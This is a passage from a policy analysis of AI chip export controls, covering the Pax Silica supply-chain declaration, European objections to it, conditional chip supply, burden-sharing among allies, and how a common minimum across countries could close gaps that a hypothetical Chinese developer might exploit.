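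The declaration names two kinds of assets that the signatories will protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile country a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", which nearly describes the weakest-link problem.

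The text proposes five working groups. Their names leave a lot open, but some could help to build a common minimum:

| Proposed working group | Possible use for export controls |
|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy frameworks | Little |
| Adoption of SI in key sectors | Easier access to AI as a reward for members |
| Supply chain cooperation | A shared record of who supplies what |
| Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs | Joint checks on cargo |
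| SI security and resilience | Common items, ownership tests and refusals |

The AI supply chain security declaration does not require any signatory to change its law. It calls for stronger enforcement of existing national policies, and it contains no common list of controlled technologies or binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) points out. It therefore settles none of the parts that have to match across countries. For example, the declaration would not prevent Singapore from signing it and still letting a Chinese company rent chips.

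The list of signatories also matches the known gaps poorly. South Korea, with its memory makers, and Japan, with its equipment makers, have signed. As of 15 November, the Netherlands and Taiwan had not signed, and neither had Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk that month.

The funding is just as uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A separate project, the Silicon Highway, would begin in Panama and compare shipping records with customs declarations to identify suspicious cargo. The department offered up to $50 million for it, but the public grant listing showed total funding of $0.

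The cargo project is the most practical part of the plan. If suppliers and customs agencies agreed to share records, a system that compared the seller's invoice with the declaration at the next port might catch misleading descriptions like the one on the servers Malaysia seized in October. But the servers in the known cases went through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so Panama will provide only a limited test.

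### Why did Europeans object to the draft?

Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments disliked the draft declaration's vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Some wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive, because they feared that Washington could otherwise cite the declaration whenever it wanted allies to adopt a new restriction.

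The objection to the declaration's definitions has merit. An exporter can check whether a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is above 4,800, but two honest officials could disagree for years about whether a technology creates "undue economic leverage". The declaration isn't binding, so this vagueness does little harm for now. It would do more harm if a government treated the declaration as a control list, or as proof that an ally had already agreed to a restriction.

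The dispute over wording was partly legal. The EU's AI Act defines artificial intelligence and attaches duties to it, so using the term "super intelligence" in an international text could cause confusion. The Commission asked for a note saying it understood the term to mean artificial intelligence, and the final text has a similar footnote for some participants. 凤凰网 adds that Washington hoped to use Pax Silica to promote lighter regulation, which made Europeans more suspicious of the group on policy frameworks.

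In June, France raised a deeper objection, calling the whole initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which relayed an earlier Euronews report.

On 11 November, the EU's member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but it still didn't have authority to sign by the 15th. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days. There has been no public report that any of them did.

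### Should countries have to earn their chips?

Most countries that host data centres can't make AI chips, so the countries that make them can set conditions. Belfield has proposed a treaty to do this, the Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, countries would regulate the most powerful AI systems at home, and an international agency would certify their rules. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

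Nuclear trade is the model. Since 1992, the main suppliers of nuclear material have generally required any buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to accept international inspections of all its nuclear sites. The condition has held fairly well because there are few suppliers and the buyers need them. But the suppliers made a large exception for India in 2008, when the United States wanted closer relations with it.

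Conditional supply suits the weakest-link problem in data centres. Dozens of host countries would struggle to agree on a minimum standard, as the large groups did in the laboratory experiments. If three or four supplier countries set the terms, each host could decide separately whether to accept them. The United States has already set such terms one deal at a time, as with Humain and G42 in the Gulf.

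Belfield's version would require much more. The agency doesn't exist, and countries would have to agree on what safe AI regulation is before anyone could certify it. The United States has no binding federal safety standard for AI, so it might not qualify for certification itself. It would also have to stop selling H200s to China unless the agency certified China's rules. It would be easier to start with a narrower condition, under which a country gets chips without individual licences if it checks who owns its data centres' customers, counts large rentals and investigates missing hardware.

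Host governments will ask what they get in return. Elcano thinks Pax Silica divides countries into allies, which help to build the technology, and clients, which may buy it on American terms and would be supplied after the allies in a shortage. The Atlantic Council notes that members will get "concierge" help with buying American AI, but that their own companies appear unable to join the consortiums selling it abroad. A government that took political risks to qualify may decide that this is too little. The second-tier countries under the Diffusion Rule objected mainly to their status, and a scheme with published conditions that any country can meet avoids some of that resentment.

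### How could allies share the losses?

Park suggests that the United States offset its allies' costs but leaves open what it should pay for. Compensating a company for each lost Chinese sale would be simple but wasteful. Suppose a manufacturer sells €20 billion of machines a year, loses €4 billion of Chinese orders and resells €3 billion of those machines to other customers. The company would receive €4 billion, although its revenue fell by only €1 billion. A guarantee that covered only the shortfall in total sales below an agreed level, here €20 billion, would cost €1 billion. It would cost nothing in a boom, when other customers bought every machine.

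The sums on offer so far are small. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the State Department $500 million over five years to work with allies on chips and telecoms. The Pax Silica Fund would add $250 million, which the department intends to spend on minerals, factories and supply chains. Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act could cost ASML at least €5 billion, and the whole fund would cover about a twentieth of that.

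Insurance against Chinese retaliation may be better value. In the game between two allies, the threat of retaliation raised the trust an ally needed in its partner from 57% to 86%. A promise from the other allies to cover the loss would lower it back to 57%, and they would have to pay only if China carried out its threat. Elcano suggests that Pax Silica could eventually include shared reserves and supply insurance. A shared stock of rare-earth magnets, for example, would have helped the European and Japanese carmakers that ran short in 2025, but a stockpile wouldn't make up for ASML or Samsung losing the Chinese market.

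Governments can compensate allies in some ways without spending money. Licence-free trade under an exception like IEC saves an ally's companies time, and exemption from the foreign direct product rule lets the ally's government decide on its own exports. These rewards last only as long as the ally keeps its controls, which avoids the problem that temporary payments had in laboratory experiments.

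### One buyer in three countries

A hypothetical developer in Hangzhou wants 2,000 H100s and access to the best closed AI model. It owns a subsidiary in each of countries A, B and C. All three countries forbid shipping AI chips to China, but their other laws differ. The example leaves out American rules on foreign-made goods to show what national laws can do alone.

- Country A restricts sales and large rentals to companies with a Chinese parent. It has no rule on model access.
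- Country B controls only goods that cross its border.
- Country C restricts sales to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, and makes AI providers refuse such customers. It has no rule on rentals.

| Attempt by the local subsidiary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 2,000 chips and keep them there | Refused | Legal | Refused |
| Sign a cloud contract for 2,000 chips | Refused | Legal | Legal |
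| Open an API account | Legal | Legal | Refused |

Four of the nine attempts fail, but country B allows all three things the developer wants, so the refusals in A and C only change where it does business.

Suppose the three governments adopt a common minimum. They require a licence to sell or rent more than 12 million TPP (757 H100s) to any company that is headquartered in China or more than half Chinese-owned, wherever the chips are. They normally refuse these licences. Providers of the most capable closed models check who owns their business customers and turn away any company that fits the same description. Each country also agrees not to grant a licence that another has refused.

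The countries can keep different laws. Country A already has a suitable export law and only has to change its ownership test and add a rule for AI providers. Country B has no power over sales within its borders, so it limits chips through data centres' operating permits and passes a short law on model access. Country C extends its trade law to rentals. A penalty might be a fine in one country and the loss of a permit in another.

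| Attempt | Under the common minimum | What the developer can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Refused in all three | A front company with false owners; smuggling; small purchases |
| Cloud contract | Refused in all three | Hidden ownership; small rentals; a fourth country |
| API account | Refused in all three | A reseller; a private person's account; an open-weight model |

Small orders can let the developer get several times as many chips as the limit allows. If each of the three countries applies the limit separately, the developer can rent 757 chips in each, for a total of 2,271, which is more than it wanted. If purchases and rentals also have separate limits, it can get 4,542. The governments can prevent this by counting everything the developer and its subsidiaries buy or rent in all three countries together, which would leave it with 757. To do this, they need a shared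 record of each large customer's ultimate owner and computing power.

Recognising each other's refusals deals with a different trick, in which country A turns down the subsidiary and the developer forms a new company in C to apply again. If officials record refusals by ultimate owner, C can match the new application to the earlier refusal. A front company that names a Thai businessman as its owner will pass this check until somebody investigates. The evidence may then be split, with bank records in A and the licence application in C, so the agreement has to let investigators combine it.

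API access is the hardest to block, because the developer can still buy it through a reseller or use an open-weight model instead. The common minimum denies the developer only the closed model's advantage over open-weight models, and only while resellers enforce the rule.

A fourth country, D, stays outside the agreement and has many data centres. If D gets its chips from A, B and C, they can require the same ownership test and rental limit as a condition of supply. They can't do this if D's data centres use Chinese chips, but that gap is small for now.

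### Does the least willing member set the minimum?

An agreement that needs everyone's consent gives the most reluctant government a lot of power. Suppose five governments negotiate a limit on unlicensed rentals, and the strictest limits they would accept are 500, 750, 1,000, 2,000 and 20,000 H100s. If all five must agree, the limit is 20,000, which is enough to train a strong model. Hirshleifer reached the same result for public goods. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, can't adopt a control that Russia opposes.

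The other four countries' options depend on what the fifth supplies. If it only hosts data centres, they can agree on 2,000 and attach that limit to the chips they send it. If it is the only maker of a machine that the control depends on, they can't leave it out and must pay it, put pressure on it or accept its limit. Separate agreements on lithography, memory and data centres would therefore probably be stricter than one agreement covering everything, because a country that blocked progress on one item wouldn't hold up the rest.

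A member can set stricter controls than the minimum. Doing so can achieve a lot if that member is the sole supplier, as the Netherlands is for extreme ultraviolet machines, but almost nothing if other members sell something just as good.

The level can also rise over time. The Russian list grew by 12 codes in nine months, and the Dutch have extended their equipment controls twice since 2023. But the Russia coalition was reacting to a war, and the Dutch knew what Washington might do if they didn't act. An agreement on AI chips would need a fixed date to review its thresholds, because a limit that stops a frontier-scale cluster this year may allow one three years from now as chips and methods improve.

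Who judges whether an ally's controls are equivalent may matter as much as where the minimum is set. Under License Exception IEC and the MATCH Act, the United States decides. An ally that has angered China by passing a law needs some assurance that the United States won't declare the law inadequate after the next election. A joint panel could make the first assessment, and countries could be required to give several months' notice before withdrawing recognition. The United States would probably want an exception for emergencies, and after the 19 days without Fable, its allies would want that exception to be narrow.

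A low common minimum does harm when countries also accept each other's rules as equivalent to their own. Suppose the five governments settle on 20,000 H100s and the United States then accepts that limit in place of its own limit of 757. A Chinese company could rent 26 times as much computing power in a member country as it can today. To avoid this, the United States could use the item-by-item approach in BIS's table, recognising a partner's rule where it is as strict as the US rule and keeping the US licence requirement for everything else.
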